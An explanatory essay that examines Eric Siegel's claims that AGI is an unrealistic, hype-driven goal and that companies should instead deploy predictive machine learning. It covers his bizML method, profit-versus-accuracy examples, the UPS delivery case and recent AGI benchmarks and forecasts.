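# Eric Siegel's argument that talk of artificial general intelligence is hype that distracts from practical machine learning

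## Eric Siegel's career and method for putting machine learning to use

Eric Siegel is a machine learning consultant, author and former Columbia University professor. Siegel argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), software capable of any intellectual task humans can do, is not a realistic goal. He says talk of AGI is hype that distracts companies from machine learning (ML), a less glamorous technology that already makes money. In ML, a computer derives a model from data instead of following rules written by hand. Siegel complains that businesses too often build such models and then never use them.

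### Career and commercial interests

Siegel spent about six years in Columbia's natural language processing group and received a doctorate in computer science in 1998. In a 2024 episode of the BRITE Ideas podcast, *Don't lose the AI predictive forest for the genAI trees*, Siegel recalled leaving the group convinced that computers would never use language as fluently as people do, a belief that chatbots have since overturned. Siegel then taught at the graduate level at Columbia for a few years before working as an independent consultant for more than two decades. In 2009 Siegel founded Predictive Analytics World, a conference series on the commercial use of machine learning that is now called Machine Learning Week.

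Siegel wrote his first book, *Predictive Analytics* (2013), to get people interested in the subject. He later held a one-year professorship at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. His second book, *The AI Playbook* (MIT Press, 2024), has a more impatient tone and is about why companies fail to use models that work. Siegel also writes a column for Forbes, and he co-founded and runs Gooder AI, a startup whose software estimates how much money a predictive model would earn or save.

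Siegel therefore earns a living from the technology he recommends, through consulting, conferences, books, a training course and keynote speeches. He said on the podcast Value Driven Data Science that clients had commissioned 160 keynotes by mid-2024. He gains when companies move money from chatbots to prediction, though this does not make his argument wrong. He also has some interest in generative AI, since Machine Learning Week now has a sister conference on it.

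### How a predictive model drives a decision

Siegel favours machine learning that scores individual cases to drive decisions about them, which he now calls predictive AI. Its older name is predictive analytics, which Siegel (2016), in *Predictive analytics*, distinguished from forecasting. A forecast estimates how many ice cream cones Nebraskans will buy next month, whereas predictive analytics identifies the individual Nebraskans most likely to be holding one.

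Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. A large language model (LLM), the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a generative model that has learned from very large amounts of text. It also works by prediction, in this case of the next word. For that reason Siegel told Roell, in *The best books on Machine Learning* (2024), that predictive and generative AI share broadly the same core technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, make the same distinction but rank the two differently from Siegel. They think poorly of predictive AI and are much more positive about generative AI, according to Collins (2026), in *Narayanan and Kapoor’s AI Snake Oil*.

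A phone company that wants to know which customers are about to leave, for example, starts with a table of past customers, one per row. Each row lists facts about the customer, such as dropped calls, usage and billing, and ends with the outcome: whether the customer left or stayed. Data scientists call the outcome the label or dependent variable. For many business uses, past records already contain the labels. For others, such as spotting disease in X-rays, people must add them by hand.

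Learning software then searches the table for patterns that connect the facts to the outcome, and stores them as a formula or a set of if-then rules, which is called the model. The data scientists test the model on rows they held back from the learning, because a pattern that fits only the customers it was learned from is useless.

The model takes facts about a current customer and returns a score, effectively a probability between 0 and 100 percent. To use it, someone has to choose a cut-off and an action, such as offering a discount only to customers who score above the cut-off. The score can be useful even if nobody knows why customers leave. In a talk that Jeffrey Henning reported in Researchscape's *predictive analytics for market researchers*, Siegel described a firm whose Earthlink email users became customers at five times the rate of its Hotmail users. The firm could act on that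 without knowing the reason.

### The six steps of bizML

*The AI Playbook* sets out a business practice that Siegel calls bizML. He wants it to replace CRISP-DM, a standard process for data projects that is about thirty years old and, in his opinion, is written in technicians' language. Under bizML, business staff and data scientists decide together what the model should predict, how well it should predict it, and what the company will do with the predictions. Vijay Mehrotra, who reviewed the book in INFORMS's *Machine Learning Deployments Need to “Change”* (2024), gives the steps' short names as value, target, performance, fuel, algorithm and launch. A company can apply all six to a mass mailing, an example Siegel has used for years.

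The first step, value, is to set the deployment goal, which pairs a prediction with an action. For the mailing, the company will predict who is likely to respond and send brochures only to those people. At this stage, the marketing managers have to agree to actually cut the list. The data scientists have to say whether past mailings can support the prediction and what it will take to feed the scores into the mailing system. If a model later proves too hard to integrate, Siegel considers that a failure of planning.

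The target step turns the rough idea of what to predict into an exact definition. In Siegel's example, a subscription business might predict which customers who have subscribed for at least three months and spent at least a certain amount will cancel within the next three months and not come back a month later. Siegel warns that a real definition may be three times as long. The mailing team would have to decide how many weeks a customer has to respond and whether a returned purchase counts. Only the business side knows which of these details matter. Mehrotra recognised the problem, having often seen models that made monthly forecasts for staff who had to decide by the day or the hour.

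At the performance step, data scientists and managers choose their measures and set the level required to approve the launch. The data scientists measure how well the model predicts, while the managers look at costs and returns, which in this example are the price of a brochure and the value of a sale.

Siegel told Henning's audience that preparing the data takes 80 percent of the hands-on time, and that a project needs a few thousand cases in which the predicted event happened, plus many more in which it did not. A mailing to a million people with a 1 percent response rate supplies 10,000 cases in which someone responded. On BRITE Ideas, Siegel emphasized the label most, the column that records the outcome to be predicted, because a model can tolerate errors in the other columns. For example, money spent on a patient is a poor label for medical need, since it reflects the treatment the patient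 got. Business staff are the people likely to notice this kind of problem.

Data scientists are mainly responsible for training the model, the algorithm step, though Stackpole allows for business input here too in *The AI Playbook*, a summary for MIT Sloan. Managers can treat the inside of the model as a black box, but they need to understand what goes in, what the score means and how the company will use it. Siegel compares this knowledge to driver's education rather than a mechanic's training.

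At launch, the company begins using the scores and mails only the people above the cut-off. The manager in charge of the operation has to authorise this, and Siegel says a manager who wasn't involved in the earlier steps usually stops the project. After launch, someone must monitor the model and periodically update it with new data.

### Why Siegel measures profit and not accuracy

Siegel also uses the mailing to teach his main quantitative lesson. A company mails a million letters at $2 each, 1 percent of the recipients respond, and each response brings in $220. A model then identifies a quarter of the list that is three times as likely as average to respond. The first two rows below are Siegel's figures, as Researchscape gives them, and the third is calculated from them by subtraction.

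| Group | Letters | Cost | Responses | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | 10,000 (1%) | $2,200,000 | $200,000 |
| Best-scoring quarter | 250,000 | $500,000 | 7,500 (3%) | $1,650,000 | $1,150,000 |
| Everyone else | 750,000 | $1,500,000 | 2,500 (0.33%) | $550,000 | –$950,000 |

Profit rises more than fivefold, entirely because the company sends fewer letters. A letter pays for itself when the chance of a response is above 2/220, or about 0.9 percent. The average for the whole list is just above that threshold, but a large group on the list is well below it.

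The model is bad by ordinary standards, since 97 in 100 of the people it picks do not respond. If its top quarter is treated as a prediction that those people will respond and the others will not, it is correct for 75.5 percent of the list. A model that predicts nobody will respond is correct for about 99 percent of the list but earns nothing, because the company would post no letters. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but in this mailing a wasted letter costs $2 and a missed buyer costs $218.

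Siegel calls the general point the Prediction Effect, meaning that a little prediction goes a long way. Barry Leventhal, a marketing statistician outside Siegel's circle, likewise found that direct-marketing models generally score poorly on statistical fit but still have significant business value.

Card fraud shows why a manager needs to judge the costs. On Value Driven Data Science, Siegel put the average American cost at $500 for a fraudulent charge that gets through and $100 for a legitimate charge that the bank blocks by mistake. If *p* is the probability of fraud, letting a charge through costs 500*p* on average and blocking it costs 100(1 – *p*), so blocking saves money once *p* exceeds one in six. Siegel then supposed that a $5 coupon for each wrongly blocked customer might halve the second cost. The cut-off would then drop to one in eleven, so the bank should block more charges even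 though the model is the same.

Technical measures cannot capture a change like that. The most popular, the area under the curve (AUC), measures how often a model gives a fraudulent charge a higher score than an honest one. An AUC of 0.83 means it does so for 83 pairs in 100, but it does not measure how much money the model makes or saves. Siegel wants projects to keep using such measures in development and to add profit or savings beside them. Gooder AI's software calculates these financial measures, and Siegel's own conference, Machine Learning Week, has given the product a session titled *Profit, Not AUC! Using Gooder AI to Maximize Predictive AI's Value*, though this commercial interest does not make the arithmetic wrong.

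However, the mailing example overstates the value of prediction in two ways. It counts the full $220 price as gain, ignoring the cost of the goods. It also attributes every sale to the letter, although some of those people would have bought anyway. The second objection also appears in an article from Predictive Analytics World, Siegel's conference. According to the article, a campaign should be judged by the extra revenue it causes, and ordinary response models predict the wrong thing. Uplift modelling addresses this by predicting how much contact would change a person's behaviour. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign used it to avoid knocking on doors where a visit would lose votes. Siegel concedes that uplift modelling is much harder to do because it needs data from a designed experiment.

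### Package delivery at UPS

Siegel describes the parcel company UPS, one of the cases in *The AI Playbook*, at length in *To Deploy Machine Learning, You Must Manage Operational Change* (Machine Learning Times, 2023). A typical UPS centre sends out 55 trucks with 300 packages each. Staff load them between about 4 and 7 in the morning, so planning has to begin the evening before or earlier, when up to 30 percent of the next day's deliveries were still missing from the system. UPS built a model that predicted how likely each of the roughly 200 million possible delivery addresses in the United States was to receive a delivery. The planning system added the most likely addresses, such as those above 80 percent, to the list of known packages and assigned them all to trucks. It updated the predictions about every two minutes and dropped those that never turned into real packages.

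Although the model worked, the project nearly failed. In 2005 the trade paper Computerworld reported problems at about a third of the 300 or so centres that had the system. Experienced loaders who recognised an address moved the package to the truck where they thought it belonged without recording the change, so drivers set out to deliver packages that were on other trucks. Jack Levis, who ran the project, sent trainers to each centre with orders to stay until its staff met a scorecard. Some loaders who kept their old habits were reassigned to areas where they would not know the addresses. The deployment team grew to about 450 people, and Levis estimates that deployment took two thirds of the effort.

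UPS credits the system with saving 85 million miles of driving a year. Levis informally attributes 10 to 25 percent of that, or roughly 8 to 21 million miles, to the predictive model itself, and the rest to related changes such as central planning. UPS later added ORION, a system that prescribes each driver's route, and the two together came to save 185 million miles and more than $350 million a year. Chiappinelli, in *Buzzwords, Hidden Dimensions, and Innovation*, credits ORION alone with 100 million miles, which matches the difference between the two totals. The predictive model therefore directly accounts for between 5 and 11 percent of the combined mileage, though its predictions also made ORION's routes more useful. The case is good evidence that deployment is the hard part, but weaker evidence for the power of prediction. It doesn't test bizML, a name Siegel coined long after UPS had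 done the work.

### What reviewers found useful and missing

Mehrotra's most serious complaint is that, in discussing this same case, Siegel "still places machine learning at the center of the universe" and gives relatively little attention to ORION, the prize-winning system that turned the predictions into savings. In most companies, Mehrotra argues, a model is one component among people, processes and other software, and few data scientists have the training or the interest to change all of these. Mehrotra also finds many of the book's ideas familiar from earlier authors, including James Taylor, whose *Digital Decisioning* Siegel has recommended as a pioneering work.

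Mehrotra still judged the book a major contribution, mainly because it puts deployment at the centre of every step and teaches managers enough about probability to take part. TechTalks' *How to succeed in applied machine learning* (2024) also valued the backward planning, which courses tend to skip by giving students a clean dataset and going straight to modelling. LaRock (2024), in *Book Review*, was more enthusiastic and recommended the book to everyone with a stake in a machine learning project.

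Some sympathetic readers get details of Siegel's method wrong. LaRock lists the six steps as define, measure, act, learn, iterate and deploy, which are not Siegel's. The TechTalks review describes an imaginary team that agrees on an accuracy percentage, the measure Siegel warns against. Siegel might not mind LaRock's error, since he has said the practice could just as well have five or eight steps as long as managers take part throughout.

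Siegel has been firmer in some interviews than in others about whether the bizML method applies to generative AI. In SAP's interview *A playbook for machine learning projects that work*, Siegel said that generative AI projects should follow a broadly similar sequence. Asked the same question on Value Driven Data Science in mid-2024, Siegel's simple answer was no, because bizML is for models that score individual cases. Siegel said generative AI needs its own version, which would also have to begin with a specific use and a way to measure its value.

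## The argument that "AI" is an empty term and AGI an unrealistic goal

Siegel's method requires every project to define its target exactly, and he holds the field of artificial intelligence to the same standard. In his June 2023 Harvard Business Review essay, *The AI Hype Cycle Is Distracting Companies*, he argued that "AI" either means AGI or means nothing. A year later he also argued that nobody has good reason to expect AGI within decades. These arguments need different evidence because the first is about what a word means and the second is a forecast.

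### The definitional dilemma

The 2023 argument has four steps.

1. Engineers can build something only if they can measure how close they are to it.
2. Every definition of AI short of AGI fails this test. Some are circular, such as "intelligence demonstrated by machines". Some list methods, such as machine learning or speech recognition, although using one of these does not make a system intelligent. The rest set a target that moves.
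3. "AI" therefore means AGI or it means nothing.
4. Nobody knows whether or when anyone could build AGI.

Siegel concludes that a company calling an ordinary predictive model "AI" is selling it as a step toward something that may never exist. He thinks this harms the projects that build such models.

His first example of a moving target is the Turing test, which a computer passes if people chatting with it cannot tell it from a human. Siegel says that people learn the tricks, so any given system will pass at most once, and that fooling people is of little use anyway. His second example is the "AI effect", in which people regard chess or face recognition as a mark of intelligence only until a computer can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that AI is whatever machines haven't done yet.

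AGI avoids these problems because someone could test for it, at least in principle. Siegel imagines a benchmark of 1,000,000 tasks. It would include tens of thousands of complicated email requests to a virtual assistant, instructions a manager might give a warehouse worker, and one-paragraph briefs telling the machine to run a Fortune 500 company at a profit.

### Whether the premises hold

The argument's first step is true of a project but doubtful for a field. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life and doctors have no single measure of health, yet both make progress because each study or treatment has a narrower, measurable aim. Researchers in AI, a subject Siegel once taught in Columbia's graduate course, work the same way, with separate tests for translation, chess or programming.

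His complaint is stronger against vendors. As Collins points out, products sold as AI range from simple decision rules and linear regression to large language models, so a buyer learns very little from the label. But a term that covers too much still has a meaning, and a buyer can ask which kind of AI a product uses.

The second step is also weaker than it looks, because the AI effect describes how people react to a success and doesn't stop anyone from fixing a definition beforehand. "Software that does what only people could do in 1950" is a dull definition, but it doesn't change as software improves. Siegel would reply that such software does not deserve the word "intelligent". He may be right, but that shows only that the word is too grand, which is a milder criticism than saying it has no meaning.

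The million-task benchmark is another problem for Siegel's argument. If a million tasks can define AGI, ten thousand of them can define something more modest, and a system that passes 400,000 has made measurable progress. The benchmark is also broader than Siegel's definition of AGI, which covers intellectual tasks and so should exclude warehouse tasks.

Other researchers have since proposed a much smaller test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its co-authors include Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype whose views Siegel cites in support of his own. The test covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human cognition, using tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give people. Each ability counts for 10 points,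 and 100 points means AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
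| Total | 27 | 57 |

Siegel wrote in 2024 that OpenAI was hinting GPT-5 could be superintelligent. On this test, GPT-5 fell well short of an educated adult and scored zero for storing new memories. The scores are more than a year old, but they show that people can measure partial progress toward AGI if they agree on a definition.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to calculating the total as a plain average, because strength in one ability can then hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in everything except memory storage would score 90 percent, even though it could not learn its users' names. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) faults the definition for leaving open whether performing well when prompted is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues limit their claim to human-level cognition and do not try to predict automation, so a perfect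 score would not show that a system could run one of Siegel's Fortune 500 companies.

The field has no agreed definition of AGI. Hanna and Bender, two other critics of AI hype, complain in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that definitions tend to suit whoever is trying to build it. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no one-sentence definition. In 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital projected AGI for that year and defined it as "the ability to figure things out". Siegel replied in *Incoherent AGI Hype Spurs An Industrywide Pivot To Hybrid AI* that this only repeats the old circular definition of AI as a machine that can reason. He wrote that AGI originally meant a virtual human that could do a whole job unaided, and that its promoters are loosening the term as that goal proves difficult.

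Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*). It was his second such declaration of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he based the first on the popularity of AI agents. These declarations support Siegel's complaint about hype, but they weaken the third step of his dilemma. In 2023 that step took AGI to be the one clear meaning "AI" could have, but by 2026 Siegel was objecting that the meaning of AGI had become just as loose.

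### The Great AI Myth and its three fallacies

Siegel's fourth step, that nobody knows whether AGI is possible, is fair, but it doesn't show that AGI is unrealistic. He gave a separate argument for that in *The Great AI Myth*, published in Forbes in July 2024. The myth is the belief that technology is advancing along a continuum of better and better intelligence and will eventually surpass all human intellectual abilities. Siegel traces belief in AGI to three fallacies.

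The single solution fallacy, a term Siegel takes from the machine learning executive Richard Heimann, is the idea that one invention could make human problem-solving obsolete. On this view, nobody needs to work directly on climate change or poverty, because the machine will solve both. He considers this the opposite of good business, which solves particular problems for particular customers.

The sci-fi fallacy is the mistake of treating science fiction as evidence of what is plausible because some of it has come true. Siegel says his iPhone seems very "Star Trek" to him, but that is no reason to expect teleportation.

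Siegel's main objection is to the intelligence spectrum fallacy, which is to treat each improvement in machine learning as a step toward AGI, on the assumption that a better system must be smarter. He quotes a comparison to building a ladder to the moon, in which every rung brings the climber closer but no number of rungs will be enough.

The first two fallacies do little to show that AGI is out of reach. Someone who believes in AGI because of films may still be right. If software could do any intellectual task humans can do, it could also solve their problems, so the single solution idea is a fallacy only if AGI is impossible or very far off, which is the point in dispute. The third is relevant to the forecast because calling it a fallacy challenges the main reason people give for expecting AGI, which is that the systems keep improving.

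### The claim that machines improve only with labelled data

In *AI is a Big Fat Lie* (2019), Siegel argued that improvements in machine learning would not lead to general ability because they come almost only on tasks with labelled data. The software tries a change, checks the results against the labels and keeps the change if the score goes up. A neural network might go from recognising 90 percent of the trucks in a set of photographs to 95 percent, but it would get better only at recognising objects.

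His best example was Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. IBM had labeled data in the form of 25,000 questions from past shows, each with its answer. For each question, Watson made yes-or-no predictions about whether each of thousands of candidate answers was correct, until it found one with high confidence. Siegel expected no talking computers because "there's no labeled data for 'talking like a person'".

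Chatbots have shown that prediction to be wrong. They learn by guessing the next word of a text, a method researchers call self-supervised learning. The next word is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and almost any writing can be used. Later stages of training use people's ratings of the model's answers and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

Part of Siegel's premise is still right, since training needs some way to score an attempt, and the next word is a kind of label. But he wrongly inferred that a system could improve only at the task it was scored on. Models that learned to predict the next word also learned to translate, hold a conversation and write software. The 2024 essay does not mention labelled data, so it presents the intelligence spectrum fallacy without the mechanism that once explained it.

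### Whether ability lies on one scale

In 2019 Siegel criticized a chart that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, had shown in a talk. On the chart, an arrow runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee and a village idiot to the physicist Ed Witten, and AI advances along it. Siegel objects that human common sense is a peculiar set of abilities, not a stage that every developing intelligence must pass through. Bostrom warns against imagining machines as human, but Siegel considers the chart an example of that mistake.

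The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains, appears to do what Siegel says cannot be done, because it gives every AI model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had taken all the same tests, so the researchers fitted a formula that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together:

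score = σ(α(*C* – *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^–*x*)

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its α at 1. They estimate GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, which gives predicted WinoGrande scores of about 83 and 93 percent. Harder benchmarks separate the two models more widely. The overlaps between tests let the researchers compare models that never took the same one.

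The single number accounts on average for about 71 percent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. It also tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. If each improvement were confined to its own task, as Siegel claimed in 2019, a model's skill at mathematics would be little help in predicting its skill at programming, and no single number could account for so much of the variation across benchmarks.

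This is still far from Bostrom's arrow. Ho and colleagues write that one number cannot fully describe a model's abilities, though for simplicity they assumed that it could. They cite an analysis that found a second pattern in similar data, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, nicknamed "Claudiness" because it is common in Anthropic's Claude models. Their benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning, and no point on their scale represents a human. Scores may also rise together simply because developers use more computing power and work on every popular benchmark at once. The index is good evidence that current models are improving broadly, but it cannot show that the same kind of progress would lead to models that can do everything people can.

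The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give Siegel his best support on this point in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. Since there are countless goals and environments, any single score depends on how someone weights them, and another weighting would be just as reasonable. The index has this problem on a small scale. Ho and colleagues concede that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence on the results.

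Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and poor at others, with errors that few people would make. They doubt that a machine will surpass humans at virtually everything. But they also argue that a bizarre mistake does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that humans lack it, and that a machine does not need to pass through a humanlike stage before it becomes formidable. If they are right, Siegel has removed one reason for expecting AGI without giving a reason to think broad and powerful AI is far away.

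### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, want to replace the goal of AGI. They argue that human intelligence is not general either. Magnus Carlsen is the best chess player in history only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and they do not notice the abilities they lack.

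Their alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new, which avoids an endless checklist of skills. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, because a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them. For example, they would use one system to work out how proteins fold and another to fold laundry.

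Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reject the premise that human intelligence isn't general. They say the brain is extremely general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Siegel called the paper a "net positive" in his Forbes article *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. He said he had reached a similar view of human skills in 1991, just before starting his doctorate. He liked the word "adaptable" because adaptability can be measured, but he thought "superhuman" and "intelligence" kept the old science fiction appeal, and he noted that LeCun's new company had just raised a billion dollars.

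The paper gives less support to Siegel's headline than he suggests. Its mathematical argument rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. That counts against a machine that can do anything, but Siegel's AGI only has to do what humans can. When Goldfeder and colleagues assess a definition of that kind, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, they mainly object that it is inconsistent because it treats human abilities as general when they are not. They do not class it as infeasible. SAI is also very ambitious, since a system that could learn to beat people at any human task would have most of the abilities that Siegel doubts.

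LeCun argues more directly against language models as a route to general ability. If a model makes an error with probability *e* at each step, the chance it is still correct after *n* steps is (1 – *e*)^*n*. With a 1 percent error rate, that chance is about 37 percent after 100 steps. The estimate assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, so it fits a system that writes an answer straight through better than one that can run a calculation, look at the result and try again.

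### How broad current models are

Results from autumn 2026 test the prediction that specialists will win. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked experts for 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, on subjects from fluid flow and biological physics to cosmology. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less, but the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. GPT-6 Astra, working through OpenAI's standard coding tool and without human hints, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without web search. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

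One general-purpose model therefore covered more of physics than any one person could. But the problems had answers a computer could check and could be solved with known techniques, and Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once. They add that agents are poor at the earlier stages of research, such as choosing an interesting question or switching to an easier one when the first proves too hard, though they base this on experience rather than measurement.

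AI agents have also solved important open problems in mathematics, as Chandra and colleagues note. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up in finite time, along with a formal version of the proof. This settled one of the Millennium Prize problems.

In 2019 Siegel wrote that computers can only solve problems that are precisely defined. Both results are consistent with that claim, since the Navier–Stokes problem and the physics calculations had definite answers, but they do not fit his conclusion that separate systems each improve at one narrow task. Most of the tasks in his million-task benchmark are less precisely defined. Email requests are often ambiguous, and there is no agreed set of correct answers for judging a chief executive's decisions.

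### Forecasts of AGI

In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted AGI within a year or two, which Siegel dismissed as hype in *Elon Musk Predicts Artificial General Intelligence In 2 Years*. By Siegel's definition Musk was wrong, because no system in 2026 can do every intellectual task that humans can, though Huang would presumably say the prediction was close.

Siegel also disputes a much slower forecast, from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers collectively gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2047. In his 2024 essay, he cites the survey and calls the promise of AGI within mere decades dubious and unfounded. The survey question was about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter standard than Siegel's definition of AGI because it includes physical work and cost.

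The respondents answered about three years before the physics and mathematics results of autumn 2026. Their forecast is evidence against the claim that AGI is imminent, but it does little to support Siegel's claim that AGI is unrealistic.

Siegel has firmer support from a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which his own site covered in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025). Of those who responded, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. However, a researcher could share that view and still expect a different method to succeed by 2047.

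## The claim that hype about generative AI draws effort from more useful projects

Siegel also objects to the word "AI" because he thinks the expectations it raises help cause ordinary machine learning projects to fail. Since ChatGPT appeared, he has added that the money and attention companies give generative AI would often be better spent on prediction.

### From the label to an AI winter

In a 2023 essay reprinted by Machine Learning Times, Siegel argues that when a company calls a predictive model "AI", its executives come to expect something close to human ability. In his account, they then lose sight of the operation they set out to improve, such as deciding which customers get a discount. The operation never changes, so the model earns nothing. After enough disappointments, managers and investors turn against everything called AI, including the models that work.

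People in the field call such a collapse an AI winter. Siegel quotes the data scientist Usama Fayyad, who predicted in June 2022 that a third one would come within five years, by June 2027. It had not come by December 2026. Fayyad recalled that in 1991 no company would consider hiring someone who worked in AI.

The first step in the argument is the hardest to test. Siegel says only that the label makes an existing problem worse, and he does not compare projects sold as AI with similar projects sold as ML. The last step is doubtful too. American mortgage lenders adopted credit scores in the mid-1990s, soon after the AI winter Fayyad remembers, so a useful predictive model can survive an AI winter. Siegel could answer that credit scoring survived because nobody called it AI, and in 2023 he advised companies not to buy or sell "AI". He has since started using the label himself, in the term "predictive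 AI" and in the name of his company.

### How often projects failed before ChatGPT

MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group reported in *Winning With AI* (2019) that seven in ten companies they surveyed had seen little or no impact from AI. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. In the 2023 Data Science Survey by the consultancy Rexer Analytics, only 22 percent of data scientists said that models built to enable something new usually reach deployment. Siegel has used 20 percent as a rough success rate for new projects.

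These surveys asked different people different questions, so they cannot show whether the failure rate rose or fell after 2022. But they do show that failure was already common by then, so generative AI cannot be its main cause. This is consistent with Siegel's 2023 essay, which says that talk of an all-powerful AI was already hurting applied ML before ChatGPT.

Siegel also attributes problems with machine learning projects to causes other than hype. A summary in Predictive Analytics World's *Leading Blogs* lists poor visibility for stakeholders and a lack of detailed planning as key issues in both his industry survey and *The AI Playbook*. In an interview for People Managing People's *Why every org should be investing in predictive AI*, he blamed the gap between technical and business staff. The UPS project nearly failed in 2005 because loaders moved packages without recording it, not because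 of inflated hopes for AI.

### Whether generative AI takes money from prediction

Hype could still do harm by diverting budgets. Siegel usually advises most organisations to invest at least as much in predictive AI as in generative AI, which assumes that many do not. But in February 2026 he reported in *Predictive AI Thrives, Despite GenAI Stealing The Spotlight*, published in Machine Learning Times, that companies were adopting the two about equally and had been giving prediction more priority than he had realised. He even suggested that enthusiasm for generative AI helps predictive AI, because companies need prediction to make chatbots reliable.

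This concession weakens the distraction claim considerably, but the evidence for the concession is thin. Siegel inferred the balance from the programme of Machine Learning Week, which he says reflects the proposals he received. A conference that was called Predictive Analytics World for years will attract people who work on prediction. The programme also shows the number of projects rather than the money behind them, and Siegel agrees that generative AI draws much more research and startup investment.

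Siegel's commercial interest matters most for this claim because he is its only source. He chose the conference programme, owns part of the conference and receives a fee for chairing it. He disclosed this in the article, which also gave the deadline for cheaper tickets. His examples of companies using his preferred remedy, including Netflix and JPMorgan, also came from the speaker list. These ties are a reason to look for independent figures on adoption and spending, but they do not affect arguments that readers can check for themselves.

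Siegel also thinks investors have overvalued language models. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek unsettled markets with a model that competed with the leading American ones at a much lower computing cost. In Machine Learning Times' *Panic Over DeepSeek Exposes AI's Weak Foundation On Hype*, Siegel replied that the reaction rested on the false premise that LLMs are the Holy Grail. He was "gobsmacked" by the models, but he thought investors were paying for a race to AGI without evidence that anyone was approaching it. He suggested that success on a representative sample of perhaps 10,000 varied tasks would be reasonable evidence.

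His tone grew more urgent later that year, when Machine Learning Times carried two of his Forbes articles under the titles *The Agentic AI Hype Cycle Is Out Of Control* and *Our Last Hope Before The AI Bubble Detonates*. The hope in the second title is that predictive AI can make language models reliable. Investors may well have overpaid, but that would not make the models a poor purchase for a company that uses them. A customer who pays for programming help needs the code to work, whether or not AGI arrives.

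### The AI Paradox

In the more recent *The AI Paradox* (Machine Learning Times, 2026), Siegel proposes judging a system by its autonomy, meaning how much work it can do without a person involved. He reasons that machines exist to do what people would otherwise have to do, so a system that needs less supervision is potentially worth more. This argument does not depend on failure rates or budgets, and it lets him define hype as a promise of more autonomy than a system can deliver. AGI is the extreme case. He says "agentic AI", the industry's term for systems that carry out a task over many steps, is generally hype too.

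Siegel ranks predictive AI first by this measure. Someone usually has to check each paragraph or piece of code from a generative model, whereas predictive models approve card charges, choose advertisements and set flight prices without anyone checking each decision. Generative AI therefore seems more human but is less autonomous, which Siegel calls the AI Paradox.

Siegel himself raises the best objection when he says that predictive AI takes on functions that are "more forgiving". The mailing model in his example can run unsupervised, although 97 in 100 of the people it picks do not respond, because each mistake costs only $2. For other tasks, predictive AI can need more supervision than generative AI. A hospital that uses a predictive model to look for tumours will still want a doctor to check the scan, while an online shop can let a generative model translate thousands of customer reviews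 unchecked. How much review a system needs depends mainly on how often it is wrong and how much harm an error does. Siegel describes predictive and generative AI as two categories of use for machine learning, so his paradox is mostly about the jobs people give to each.

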